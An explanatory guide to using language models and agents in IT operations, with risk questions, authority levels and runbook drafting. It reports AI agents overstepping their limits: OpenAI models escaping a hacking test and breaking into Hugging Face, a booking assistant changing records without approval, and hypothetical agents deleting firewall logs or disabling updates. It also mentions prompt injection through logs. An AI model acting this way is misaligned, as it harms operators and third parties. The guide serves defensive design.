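# AI in IT operations: which drafting and analysis tasks are low-risk, and which production decisions to rule out

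## What IT operations staff do and where a language model can help

IT operations staff, whom many companies call site reliability engineers, keep an organisation's computer systems running once they are built. They watch alerts, read logs, write procedures, install new versions of software and repair things that break. Most of their work concerns production, the live systems that customers or colleagues depend on, as opposed to the copies that programmers use for testing. A production change is any action that alters a live system's data, code, configuration, access rights or traffic. Much of the job is routine, and the rest concerns incidents. An incident is a period in which a service fails, or is at credible risk of failing, to give its users what the organisation promised them.

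### An outage in a payment service

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, gives an invented example of an outage. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps data in a cache, a store in the computer's memory, with no size limit. As the cache fills the memory, the program's garbage collector, a routine that looks for data it can discard, runs more often and leaves less processor time for payments. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on reliability, describes the loop that can follow, which engineers call the "GC death spiral". Slower requests mean more requests in progress at once, each holding some memory, which causes more garbage collection.

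The checkout program calls the payment service for every order and retries when an answer takes too long. A retry can recover a lost call, but it adds to the problem if the service is already overloaded. In Google's worked example, a server that can take 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. A second later those 100 return on top of the normal traffic, so 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300 fail, and so on, even though the normal traffic hasn't grown. Retries at several layers also multiply. If the browser, the front end and the back end each make up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database behind them.

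By now payments take longer than the company's target allows. Detection happens when the monitoring system alerts the on-call engineer, who must respond when something breaks. The alert reports a symptom. The impact is the orders that customers have abandoned, and the cause is still in the release. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. By this practical definition, the first odd event or the most dramatic graph is not automatically the root cause. Monitoring also has gaps that people have to fill. PagerDuty, a company that sells alerting software, lets any employee start its incident response, and its *What is an Incident?* tells staff to start it if they are unsure.

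Triage comes next. The checkout program, the payment service and the queue behind it have probably all raised alerts, and someone has to recognise that these are one incident, send it to the team that owns the fault, and give it a severity, a grade that determines who is called and how fast. On the scale in PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, a cosmetic bug is a SEV-5 and gets a ticket, while the failure of one machine in a cluster gets a low-urgency page to the team that runs the service. A payment service that is losing orders belongs well above both. If the on-call engineer lacks the skill or authority to handle the problem, they escalate it, which means passing the alert or incident to a person or team with more of either, and may mean waking them. AWS's *Operate*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, advises organisations to decide in advance who must resolve an event and how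 to bring in more people.

Diagnosis is harder than the example above suggests, because the engineer sees the symptoms before the cause. The most prominent alerts may well come from checkout, even though the fault lies elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues distinguish localisation, which ranks the possible sources of the fault, from diagnosis, which explains the mechanism. Google's chapter warns that an overloaded service produces secondary symptoms that look like the root cause, and that in a complex case engineers are unlikely to work out the whole causal chain during the outage. It recommends checking what changed recently and considering whether to revert it. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a March 2022 outage at Google, caused by such a change, that stopped customers from completing transactions. Engineers had removed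 a database field after removing every use of it from the code, but one part of the system received new versions slowly, and its live copy still needed the field.

Mitigation is any action that reduces the harm to users, whether or not it repairs the fault. Suppose the engineer restarts the payment service. Memory empties, the garbage collector runs less often, payments speed up and the alert clears. But the same version is still running with the same unlimited cache, which begins to fill again with the next payments. The restart hides the fault only until memory fills up, so it would be a mistake to treat the cleared alert as a repair. A restart can still give staff time to find and fix the fault. Google's chapter suggests restarting servers in a GC death spiral, on the conditions that staff identify the source of the failure first and restart slowly, trying a few servers before the rest.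 A freshly started server has an empty cache, and if the service can't carry its load without a full one, the restart makes matters worse.

A rollback returns a system to its state before a change. Here it means reinstalling the previous version, which had no unlimited cache, and this removes the condition that started the chain. Reinstalling also restarts the program, so a rollback and a restart alone can produce much the same graph for the first few minutes. The difference appears only in memory use over the following hours. Zhao and colleagues don't count the recovery as complete until payments meet their target again and the downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state.

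Another advantage of a rollback is that it doesn't require a full understanding of the outage, as Mace (2020) explains in *Generic mitigations*, drawing on her work at Google. An engineer who suspects the release can roll it back without first finding the cache. Mace would judge a team by its time to mitigate, the time until users are no longer suffering, and would leave most of the investigation for afterwards. But rollbacks are not always safe, and Mace says far too many teams believe theirs is safe and learn otherwise during an outage. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a newer problem in *AI in SRE*, Google's account of AI in its own operations. As AI tools speed up the writing of code, dozens of other changes may have gone out since the last good version, and a rollback can remove a security patch along with the fault. A remedy can also do more damage than the fault it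 addresses. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, according to Walcer and colleagues, a risky procedure for shedding load failed to fix the problem and set off a cascading failure. They conclude that the risk of a mitigation should be in proportion to the severity of the outage.

Once customers can pay again, somebody writes the post-incident report, an account of what happened, why, and what the team will change. It depends heavily on what people wrote down at the time, and Google's *Incident Response* lists keeping a working record of debugging and mitigation among its basic principles. For the payment service, the changes might include a limit on the cache, an alarm on memory growth and a cap on retries (Google gives 60 a minute per process as an example). The team may also write a runbook, a written procedure for a known task or fault, often with commands to run. AWS's *OPS07-BP03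 Use runbooks to perform procedures* notes that the simplest runbook is a checklist. Zhao and colleagues class all of this as learning and judge it by whether a later incident becomes easier to resolve.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text in response to its input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions, which is why one model can handle summaries, computer code and ordinary prose. In the payment outage, it can help with several tasks that take in text and produce text. It can propose which alerts belong together, summarize thousands of log lines in a paragraph, turn the engineer's rough notes into a timeline, or point out that the trouble began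 soon after a release.

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that has tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." For example, the model might write a request for the payment service's memory use since noon. An ordinary program wrapped around the model runs that query and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request, perhaps for the list of recent releases, and the loop continues until it reaches the goal or some other stopping point.

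What an agent can do depends on the credentials (passwords and keys) held by the program that runs the model. A request to reinstall last month's software fails if the program's key only permits reading logs, but the same request changes the production system if the key permits installing software, even if the model is identical.

### Four kinds of authority

It therefore makes sense to classify these systems by what they may do without a new human decision, rather than by how capable the model is or how many agents work together. Zhao and colleagues do this, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues have a similar scale for Google. Both scales run from 0 to 4, but their levels do not match.

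| Authority | What the system may do | What a person does | Level in Zhao and colleagues | Level in Papapanagiotou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write or recommend | Chooses the evidence, judges the text and does everything that follows | 1 | 1 |
| Read-only investigation | Choose its own queries to logs and monitoring, but change nothing | Judges the findings and makes every change | 2 | 1 |
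| Approved action | Prepare one specific change and run it once authorisation arrives | Authorises that change before it runs | 3 | 2 |
| Pre-approved automatic action | Run a change from a short fixed list, within set limits, without asking each time | Writes the list and the limits, and reviews exceptions | 4 | 3 |

The difference at level 3 is the one that could cause harm, because an agent at that level needs a person's approval for each change in the survey's scale but not in Google's. It is therefore safer to refer to the levels by name than by number. Google's level 4 has no row in the table because it describes a system that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself, including in incidents that no simple written procedure covers.

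In the payment outage, the engineer uses a model for drafting when she pastes part of a log into a chat window and asks for a summary. The summary can cover only what she pasted, so if she chose the checkout logs, it will be about checkout. In read-only investigation, the system gathers the evidence itself. Google's AI Alert system intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and spends about two minutes querying monitoring, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It then attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data. Such a system could show the engineer the slow payments alongside that evening's release, but it could not act on either.

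Another Google system, AI Operator, covers the last two rows of the table. For critical operations, it investigates, selects a mitigation and waits for an engineer to accept it. For minor incidents, it carries out the mitigation itself, checks whether the alert clears within a set period, and investigates again if it does not. Most published work does not go this far. Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited could change anything.

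The distinction between the second and third rows matters most. For example, a model might confuse two version numbers and name a release from last year as the one to roll back to. If the mistake is in a draft runbook, the on-call engineer or a colleague reviewing it the next morning may spot it, and customers won't notice anything until someone runs that step. But an agent that can install software without approval could put last year's release on every payment server before anyone has looked at its reasoning.

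The blast radius of a mistaken action is the number of systems, users or records it can affect. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that, because of the speed and scale at which AI operates, its mistakes can have a far larger blast radius than a human operator's and can spread faster. Bengio and colleagues distinguish, for AI in general, between systems that produce text for people to review and agents whose failures may cause harm with no chance for people to step in. A wrong command takes effect at once, whereas staff can catch a wrong draft before using it, though someone working at two in the morning may paste it in without reading it.

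## How to tell a low-risk task from a dangerous one

To tell whether work is low-risk, a team has to assess one task at a time, looking at its inputs, the credentials it uses and what happens to its output. Knowing that a system only drafts or only reads is not enough, because a summary of last week's minor alerts and a command for deleting a customer database can both be drafts. "Help with incidents" is too broad to assess because it covers several tasks with different answers to the questions below.

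### Six questions

1. Does the output change anything by itself? If a person reads it and decides what to do, the answer is no. If another program acts on it, the answer is yes, even if everyone calls it a suggestion.
2. Can a competent person check it against the source faster than they could do the work? A timeline that links each entry to a chat message takes a few minutes to check. An explanation of a fault in unfamiliar code may take longer to check than to work out from scratch, and a busy reviewer may then approve it unread.
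3. Can someone undo an error? A rollback usually undoes a release, but nothing recalls an email that customers have read.
4. What is the blast radius? The count should include everything the credentials can reach, even if the task needs only a small part of it.
5. How long is there before harm? A wrong traffic rule can cut off users within seconds, and being able to undo an error helps only if somebody has time to do so.
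6. Would anyone notice if the model produced nothing? People soon miss a report that never arrives. An alert that a filter wrongly hides leaves the screen looking just as it does when all is well.

A task is low-risk if the AI's output changes nothing by itself, someone can check it quickly, and people would notice if something were missing. Ordinary review is enough for these tasks. If such output is slow to check or people wouldn't notice a gap, the model can still draft, but someone has to keep looking at the original source as well.

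If the output changes something, a person should authorise each change before it runs. If the damage from a bad change would be both widespread and hard to undo, or would happen before anyone could react, a person should decide on the change and make it, and the model should have no credentials to do so.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, covers many of the same points. It treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether someone can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, exposure to untrusted data, and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps instead of following a fixed procedure. None of IMDA's factors corresponds to the sixth question, which matters a great deal in operations because so much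 of the work is noticing things.

### What an error costs

A simple formula combines the answers:

expected loss per use = error rate × chance the error escapes review × loss

The second and sixth questions are about how likely an error is to escape, and the third, fourth and fifth are about how large the loss would be. The answer to the first determines whether a review can happen before the harm or only afterwards.

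Suppose a model drafts incident summaries and 10% of them contain an error that matters (all figures here are illustrative). The reviewer misses 10% of those errors, and each missed one costs $2,000 in misdirected work, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.10 × $2,000 = $20 per summary. Now suppose an agent makes production changes without review. Only 2% of its changes are wrong, but no one catches the errors and each costs $200,000, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × $200,000 = $4,000 per change.

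The second system is five times as accurate, but its expected loss is 200 times as large because its errors are ten times as likely to go uncaught and cost a hundred times as much. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore can't show that a task is safe to hand over. Better accuracy alone would cut the second system's expected loss to $20 only if its error rate fell to one in 10,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of its errors would reduce the expected loss to $400. If the team also tried each change on 1% of the servers first, and the cost of an uncaught error fell proportionally, to $2,000, the expected loss would be $4. Trying the change on a few servers helps only if the fault shows up there before the change reaches the rest.

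The formula gives an average, which can mislead. An expected loss of $4,000 here means that 49 changes in 50 cost nothing and the other costs $200,000, which a small company may not be able to absorb. A team that produces 200 of the cheap drafts a day also loses $4,000 a day, and probably more, because a person reviewing that many will read each one less carefully. If the reviewer misses half the errors, the expected loss rises to $100 per draft. A team considering whether to automate a change also needs to account for the errors and delays of people doing the same work, which the formula leaves out.

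### Fifteen tasks, sorted

The answers below assume an ordinary company with a service that customers use, and would change with different credentials or a different audience for the output. The last column gives one of the four kinds of authority from the previous section, or "person" where a person should both decide and act.

| Task | Changes anything by itself? | Quick to check? | Can someone undo an error? | Blast radius | Time before harm | Would anyone notice a gap? | Where to start |
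|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a runbook | No | Partly; commands need a trial | Yes, until someone runs it | One procedure | Days to months | Not always | Drafting |
| Summarise a log extract | No | Yes, with links to lines | Yes | One investigation | Minutes, in an incident | Often not | Drafting |
| Turn rough notes into a timeline | No | Yes | Yes | One document | Hours | Usually | Drafting |
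| Draft a post-incident report | No | Mostly | Yes, until people act on it | Future fixes | Days | Partly | Drafting |
| Draft a status update for customers | No | Yes | Not after sending | All customers | Minutes after sending | Yes | Drafting; a person sends it |
| Suggest likely causes | No | Sometimes | Yes, but not the lost time | One incident | Minutes | Often not | Drafting |
| Group related alerts, leaving all visible | No | Yes | Yes | One incident | Minutes | Yes | Read-only investigation |
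| Query production logs and monitoring | Adds load | Yes, if it records its queries | Load yes, leaked secrets no | Every system it queries | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Read-only investigation, with query limits |
| Hide alerts that look like noise | Yes | No | Not the lost time | Every service it covers | Minutes to hours | No | Person |
| Set severity where paging follows from it | Yes | Yes | Not the lost time | One incident | Minutes | Not if it is too low | Drafting; a person sets it |
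| Restart one of many identical servers | Yes | Yes | Usually | One server | Minutes | Yes | Approved action |
| Roll back a release | Yes | Partly | Often | All users, or fewer in stages | Minutes | Yes | Approved action |
| Reset an employee's password | Yes | Yes, by checking identity | Password yes, misuse no | One account | Minutes | Yes | Approved action |
| Widen access rights or open a firewall | Yes | Slow | Setting yes, exposure no | Many systems | Seconds | No | Person |
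| Delete production data | Yes | Slow | Only from a good backup | Possibly every record | Immediate | Not always | Person |

Two tasks are easy to misclassify. Hiding noisy alerts removes the evidence that would expose the model's mistakes, so it is not low-risk even though the model only classifies text. Drafting a status update is low-risk but sending one is not, so a team should keep the two steps separate even when the text looks fine.

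Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, sorted its own IT tickets in a similar way, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. The case study gives no error rate for any of the three groups.

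The first tier includes password resets, which Dayos regards as fully reversible. The fifth question casts doubt on this. If a reset gives an impostor access to an account, a second reset returns the account to its owner but doesn't recover whatever the impostor copied in the meantime, and the company's biweekly audit would probably come too late. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), a list of amendments from Australia's cyber security agency, includes a recommendation that people prove their identity when they ask for a reset. Dayos also puts "access requests" in the first tier and "permission modifications" in the third, but the boundary between them isn't obvious. Perhaps the first tier covers only standard requests.

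### When reading is not safe

An agent with read-only access can't change the data in a database, but its queries can still affect the service. Many teams treat this access as harmless. IMDA gives the example of an agent that can only read from a database and so "cannot impact the database", which is true only of the data. Every query uses processor time, memory and disk, and a database has the least to spare during an incident. In the payment outage described earlier, an agent's queries would add to the load just as customers' retries did, especially if the agent repeated queries that were slow to return.

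IMDA itself lists the risk that agents overwhelm other systems with requests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical case in which a small flaw makes agents replan repeatedly until their tool calls strain the system. Even read-only access to production therefore needs limits on the number and length of queries. Where possible, the agent should query a separate copy of the data.

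Programs also sometimes write passwords, customer details or API keys (codes that give one program access to another) into their logs by mistake. When an agent reads a line containing a key, the key enters the model's input, and perhaps a saved transcript or the systems of the company that runs the model. Deleting the line afterwards doesn't remove those copies, so the team has to revoke the key. IMDA notes that the risk increases if an agent can store sensitive data from one session to the next.

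The danger is greater still if the agent can send data out, because outsiders can often get text into a log, for example by typing it into a web form. The model may then follow that text as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to put safeguards in place before feeding logs to AI systems.

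A draft stops being just a draft once a program acts on it. Suppose the model suggests a severity for each ticket, and an older script pages staff based on that field. The model's output now determines which staff are paged, even though its permissions haven't changed. The same happens if an engineer sends suggested commands straight to a live server to save time. With the illustrative figures above, the draft's 10% error rate, no review and a $200,000 loss give an expected loss of $20,000 per use, five times that of the agent built to make changes. A team should ask the first question again whenever someone connects a new program to the output.

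### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, announced this joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies add that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering simpler options for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

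The agencies' reasons fall into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected components, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. In one of their invented scenarios, which is close to everyday operations work, a company gives an agent write access across its computers so that it can install security patches. An insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In another example, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Installing patches and maximising uptime both sound routine, and a team that sorted tasks by name alone would have called them low-risk.

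The agencies recommend deploying an agent with little access and expanding it in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw the agent's autonomy. Before deployment, an organisation should work out how an attacker might misuse the agent, settle who is legally accountable for it, and test the plan for containing a compromised agent. The agent should have an explicit list of forbidden actions and be unable to alter logs. When a situation is uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the matter to a person.

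Once an agent is running, staff should monitor its tool calls and intermediate steps as well as its final output, and check the critical parts of that output against several sources. The agencies also advise limiting resource use, which would help with the runaway queries described above, and using short-lived credentials for powerful actions.

The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. This is sensible, because the misunderstanding that leads an agent to choose the wrong command can also lead it to class that command as harmless. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it. For other actions, organisations should decide by classifying each one by impact, likelihood and reversibility.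 The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own.

The guidance rests on expert judgement and hypothetical scenarios, and gives no measured failure rates. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case, a test in which OpenAI's models were trying to solve a benchmark of hacking ability. The models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet from their test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution. The case shows that a capable agent can affect systems outside the boundary its operators had in mind. It reveals little about how often an ordinary operations agent would do so, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that its public models have. In November, the agency's *Securing AI testing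 environments* cautioned against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

In the second case, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed on 11 August, ABC News reported on an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The assistant fails the third and fourth questions because it could alter other people's records, even though booking a class sounds low-risk.

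### The case against a blanket rule

Taken literally, the May rule would exclude much useful work in IT operations. Production logs often contain customer data, so a limit to "non-sensitive" tasks could rule out read-only investigation of many outages, including the kind of investigation that Google's AI Alert carries out. It would also rule out any change, however small, that affects a critical service.

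Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the related objection that requiring a person to approve every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the Claude models, so it has an interest in the answer. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

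These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, where people can usually test the output before release, but an engineer handling an outage can't. A small share of irreversible actions can also account for most of the harm. If each of the irreversible 0.8% of calls had an expected loss of $4,000 and every other call $20, as in the illustrative examples, the irreversible calls would account for about 62% of the total expected loss. Claude also gave automated checks of system health an average risk of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. That seems right for the query itself, but too low for a check that people rely on and that misses a failing system.

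The agencies ask for approval only of high-impact actions, so Anthropic's objection to approving every action applies to a stricter rule than they proposed. The Australian Signals Directorate has also allowed more than the sentence about low-risk tasks suggests. Its cyber defence advice, also from May 2026, accepts that AI may correlate alerts and logs, draft incident updates for responders to check, and propose fixes for people to review. It also accepts automated recovery, provided that people approve destructive or irreversible steps such as restoring a system. Actions taken without approval should be narrow in scope, reversible and agreed in advance.

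"Low-risk and non-sensitive" is most workable as a description of where to begin. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand as their assurance improves. However, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, last modified in September, still includes the word "only". A team that wants to go further should be able to show its answers to the six questions for that particular task. Letting an agent read production logs is a reasonable early exception if a filter removes secrets and queries are capped. Six months of good log summaries would not justify letting it delete records, because that record gives almost no information about the loss from a wrong deletion.

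Before its September amendments, the Australian manual recommended that AI applications flag for approval any action an organisation had defined as risky. The Australian Signals Directorate now recommends human approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action. Small, reversible changes can still go ahead without approval, but an organisation can no longer satisfy the recommendation by keeping its own list of risky actions short.

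## Drafting runbooks

A model that drafts a runbook changes nothing on the live system, but a bad draft may cause harm months later. Suppose a colleague reviews the draft while the service is healthy. She has no fault to try the steps on, and the text reads well, so she approves it. Nobody opens it again until the disk fills up or the queue stops. By then the reader may be a tired on-call engineer who has never seen this fault and is relying on the runbook because there is no time to work out a fix.

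Sometimes a program, rather than a person, follows the runbook. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system that converts troubleshooting guides, the company's term for runbooks about faults, into executable workflows. *LLexus* (Las-Casas, Kumbhare and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent for much the same purpose, and *Nissist* (2024) describes a system that carries out some guide steps itself. All three start from existing guides, so any error in a guide passes into the automated version, and fewer people read the faulty step before it runs.

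Human-written runbooks are not hard to improve on. Shetty and colleagues sorted 428 comments that engineers had left on Microsoft's guides over four months. About 32% concerned missing information, 13% broken links, 11% incorrect information, 7% empty pages and 6.5% outdated content. These are shares of the feedback, so they don't show how many guides have a fault. Teams put off updating runbooks because the work is dull, and a model can help by turning a recent incident into a first draft.

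### The parts of a step

Each step of a good runbook has five parts:

- **Precondition:** what must be true before anyone runs the command, such as "last night's backup finished".
- **Command:** the exact text, with named blanks for values that change, such as the server or the time range.
- **Expected result:** what the engineer should see if the command worked, and how soon.
- **Stop condition:** the result that means "go no further", and whom to call.
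- **Rollback:** how to undo the step, or a plain warning that nobody can.

People often write down only the command. For *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators review 92 guides from nine Microsoft teams line by line. The largest group of faults, 37%, concerned clarity, mostly actions that the author hadn't described and conditions that nobody could measure. For example, "if the error rate is high" gives no threshold, while an engineer can apply "if more than 2% of payments fail for five minutes" at night. Faults in database instructions made up another 27%, often because the author had left a fixed time range in a query. Mao and colleagues recommend a template that gives each step a title, instructions and a link to every possible next step, with the condition for taking it.

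The runbook also needs a heading that lists the service and software version it applies to, its owner, the date of its last rehearsal and an expiry date.

### From sources to expiry date

Drafting a runbook starts with choosing the sources. Records of past incidents contain the commands engineers typed, existing guides contain the team's conventions, and the current configuration shows which servers and versions exist today. If the team leaves out the configuration, the model will describe the system as it was during the last incident. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that once resolved an incident can become unsafe after a change to the architecture or storage. The sources should also exclude the model's own unconfirmed advice. D'Antonio and Xie found in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025) that an agent that can read its own wrong feedback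 will rely on it and reach bad solutions.

Next, the model drafts the runbook. One way to prevent invented commands is to let the model use only commands that engineers have already written. In *FixItFlow*, Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) generated guides at Microsoft from resolved incidents with at least six comments by engineers. The model had to copy every command character by character from those comments. If an engineer had written only that she restarted the service, the guide could mention the restart but not give a command for it.

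Of the 26 engineers who rated the guides, about 62% rated them positively for clarity, 42% for factual accuracy, 23% for completeness and 19% for overall satisfaction. The paper reports that none of 13 engineers answered positively when asked whether they would adopt a guide after minor edits, although the mean score of 0.23 would fit a yes-or-no question to which three said yes. In either case, most would not adopt one. Because the guides copy commands from old incidents, they don't contain made-up ones, but a faithfully copied command may still be wrong for today's system, and the guides omit any steps that nobody typed into the comments.

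Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide was available. This seems to refer to incidents linked to Microsoft's existing guides, so it is not evidence about the generated ones. It is also weak evidence that the existing guides help, because teams tend to write guides for recurring faults, which are probably easier to fix anyway. The same problem affects Shetty and colleagues' finding that serious incidents took a mean of about 13 hours to mitigate with a linked guide and 19 hours without one.

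A less strict method is to keep tested commands as templates. When Mao and colleagues let a model compose log queries from the templates in a guide, it sometimes ignored the template, dropped conditions or mishandled special characters, so they had an ordinary program insert the values into the fixed text instead. A runbook draft should likewise reuse a tested command wherever one exists, and mark every command the model composed so that the reviewer knows which ones to check most carefully.

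Then a person checks every command and option against the documentation for the version in use. A second model can help find problems in the writing. Mao and colleagues gave a model their guidelines and some annotated examples. It found 78% of the problems that people had labelled, and 85% of the problems it reported were real. It checked mainly for unclear or incomplete instructions, so it could miss a clear instruction that deletes the wrong thing. Their agent later followed guides successfully in about 94% of tests, but only after experienced engineers had revised those guides.

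The team then rehearses the draft in a test environment with the fault present. For a full disk, they fill a test disk and have someone who didn't write the runbook follow it literally. Some tools offer a dry run, which shows what a command would change without changing it. This is a useful first check, but it can't show whether the service recovers. The example below shows why the test environment also needs the same kinds of server as production.

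After the rehearsal, the service's owner signs off. The owner knows things that aren't in any of the sources, such as which nightly job must not run twice. In D'Antonio and Xie's field study at Amazon Web Services, an agent suggested runbook edits after each incident. It once suggested checking a log file that didn't exist for that service. The model had generalised from another service's runbook, and a reviewer rejected the edit.

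Finally, the owner sets an expiry date, perhaps six months ahead or at the next major software version, whichever comes first. After that date, the alert should not link to the runbook until someone has rehearsed it again. Otherwise, old text accumulates. In the Amazon study, which covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks, the runbook collection grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. The team had no way to remove stale advice, which D'Antonio and Xie list as an open problem.

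It isn't clear that the agent made the eight engineers update their runbooks more often, either. According to the weekly figures, they made 28 changes for 77 tickets in the first phase (0.36 per ticket) and 21 changes for 155 tickets in the second (0.14 per ticket), when the agent began to suggest edits. There was no control group, so the cause could be the heavier workload, or the engineers may already have filled the most obvious gaps. Although the agent made edits easier to draft, someone still had to find time to check each one.

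### How the typical faults show

An invented command option is usually the easiest fault to notice, because the tool rejects the command with an error. The error wastes a minute in a rehearsal but is more serious during an outage. If the runbook has become a script that ignores errors, the script may continue as if the step had worked.

Commands for an old version can fail just as visibly. The database PostgreSQL renamed many of its functions in version 10, so a query that calls `pg_current_xlog_location()` now returns an error. An old command that still runs but does something else is worse. In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, `kubectl run` used to create a deployment, which Kubernetes keeps running by replacing lost copies. Since version 1.18 it has created a single pod, which Kubernetes does not replace if its machine fails. An engineer who restores a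 service with this command can close the incident and not discover the problem until that machine fails.

A runbook command that usually works can fail when the draft leaves out a precondition. For example, a runbook for full disks might include PostgreSQL's `VACUUM FULL` because it returns unused space to the disk. The command writes a new copy of the table before deleting the old one, so it fails if the disk has no room for the copy. While it runs, nobody can read or write the table. A reviewer who tests the command on a half-empty disk will not see the space problem.

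A draft can list the right commands in the wrong order. For example, it might tell the operator to restart a server before removing it from the load balancer, the component that distributes customers' requests. Customers would then get errors during the restart. Reviewers who check commands one at a time will miss this mistake, but a rehearsal with simulated traffic will show it.

The most damaging mistake in a runbook is a step that is safe on one server but destructive on another. For example, many databases have a primary server that accepts changes and one or more replicas that copy those changes. If a replica goes wrong, staff can delete its data and copy everything again from the primary, but running the same delete commands on the primary destroys the original data.

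### A full database disk

Suppose a company keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, with one primary and one replica. The team gives a model its notes from an incident last year, when a disk filled up, and asks for a runbook. The following draft is invented and contains two deliberate errors.

1. Log in to the server named in the alert and confirm that the disk is over 90% full: `df -h /data/pg`
2. List the five largest directories: `du -h --top=5 /data/pg`
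3. Stop the database: `systemctl stop postgresql`
4. Empty the data directory: `rm -rf /data/pg/*`
5. Copy the data again from the primary: `pg_basebackup -h db-primary -D /data/pg -R`
6. Start the database and confirm that disk use has fallen: `systemctl start postgresql`, then `df -h /data/pg`

The first error is in step 2, because `du` has no `--top` option. Anyone who runs the command finds out at once.

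The second error is that steps 3 to 6 are suitable only for a replica. Last year's full disk was on a replica, so rebuilding that server was sensible, but the draft applies to whichever server raised the alert. If that is the primary, step 4 deletes the live orders. Step 5 then fails because it tries to copy from the server the engineer has just stopped. The replica still has most of the data, but perhaps not the last few orders. A rehearsal on a test replica would have revealed the first error but not the second.

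The corrected version covers only the primary, and alerts from the replica link to a separate runbook. The corrected version deals with one common cause of a full disk, an unused replication slot. PostgreSQL records every change in a directory called `pg_wal`, and a replication slot makes it keep those records until a particular copy of the database has read them. If someone retires the copy but forgets to remove the slot, the records can accumulate until the disk is full.

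*Applies to: orders database, primary only, PostgreSQL 17. Owner: database team. Last rehearsed: 1 December 2026. Expires: 1 June 2027, or at the next major version. Never delete files in `pg_wal` by hand, because the database needs them to recover from a crash.*

| Step | Precondition | Command | Expected result | Stop condition | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the server's role | The database accepts connections | `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery();` | `f`, meaning primary | `t`, meaning replica: use the replica runbook. No connection: call the owner | Not needed |
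| 2. Find what fills the disk | Step 1 returned `f` | `du -h --max-depth=1 /data/pg` | `pg_wal` is the largest directory | Another directory is larger: call the owner | Not needed |
| 3. Find the slot | `pg_wal` is the largest | `SELECT slot_name, active, pg_wal_lsn_diff(pg_current_wal_lsn(), restart_lsn) AS bytes_held FROM pg_replication_slots;` | One inactive slot holds most of the space | The slot is active, or several hold space: call the owner | Not needed |
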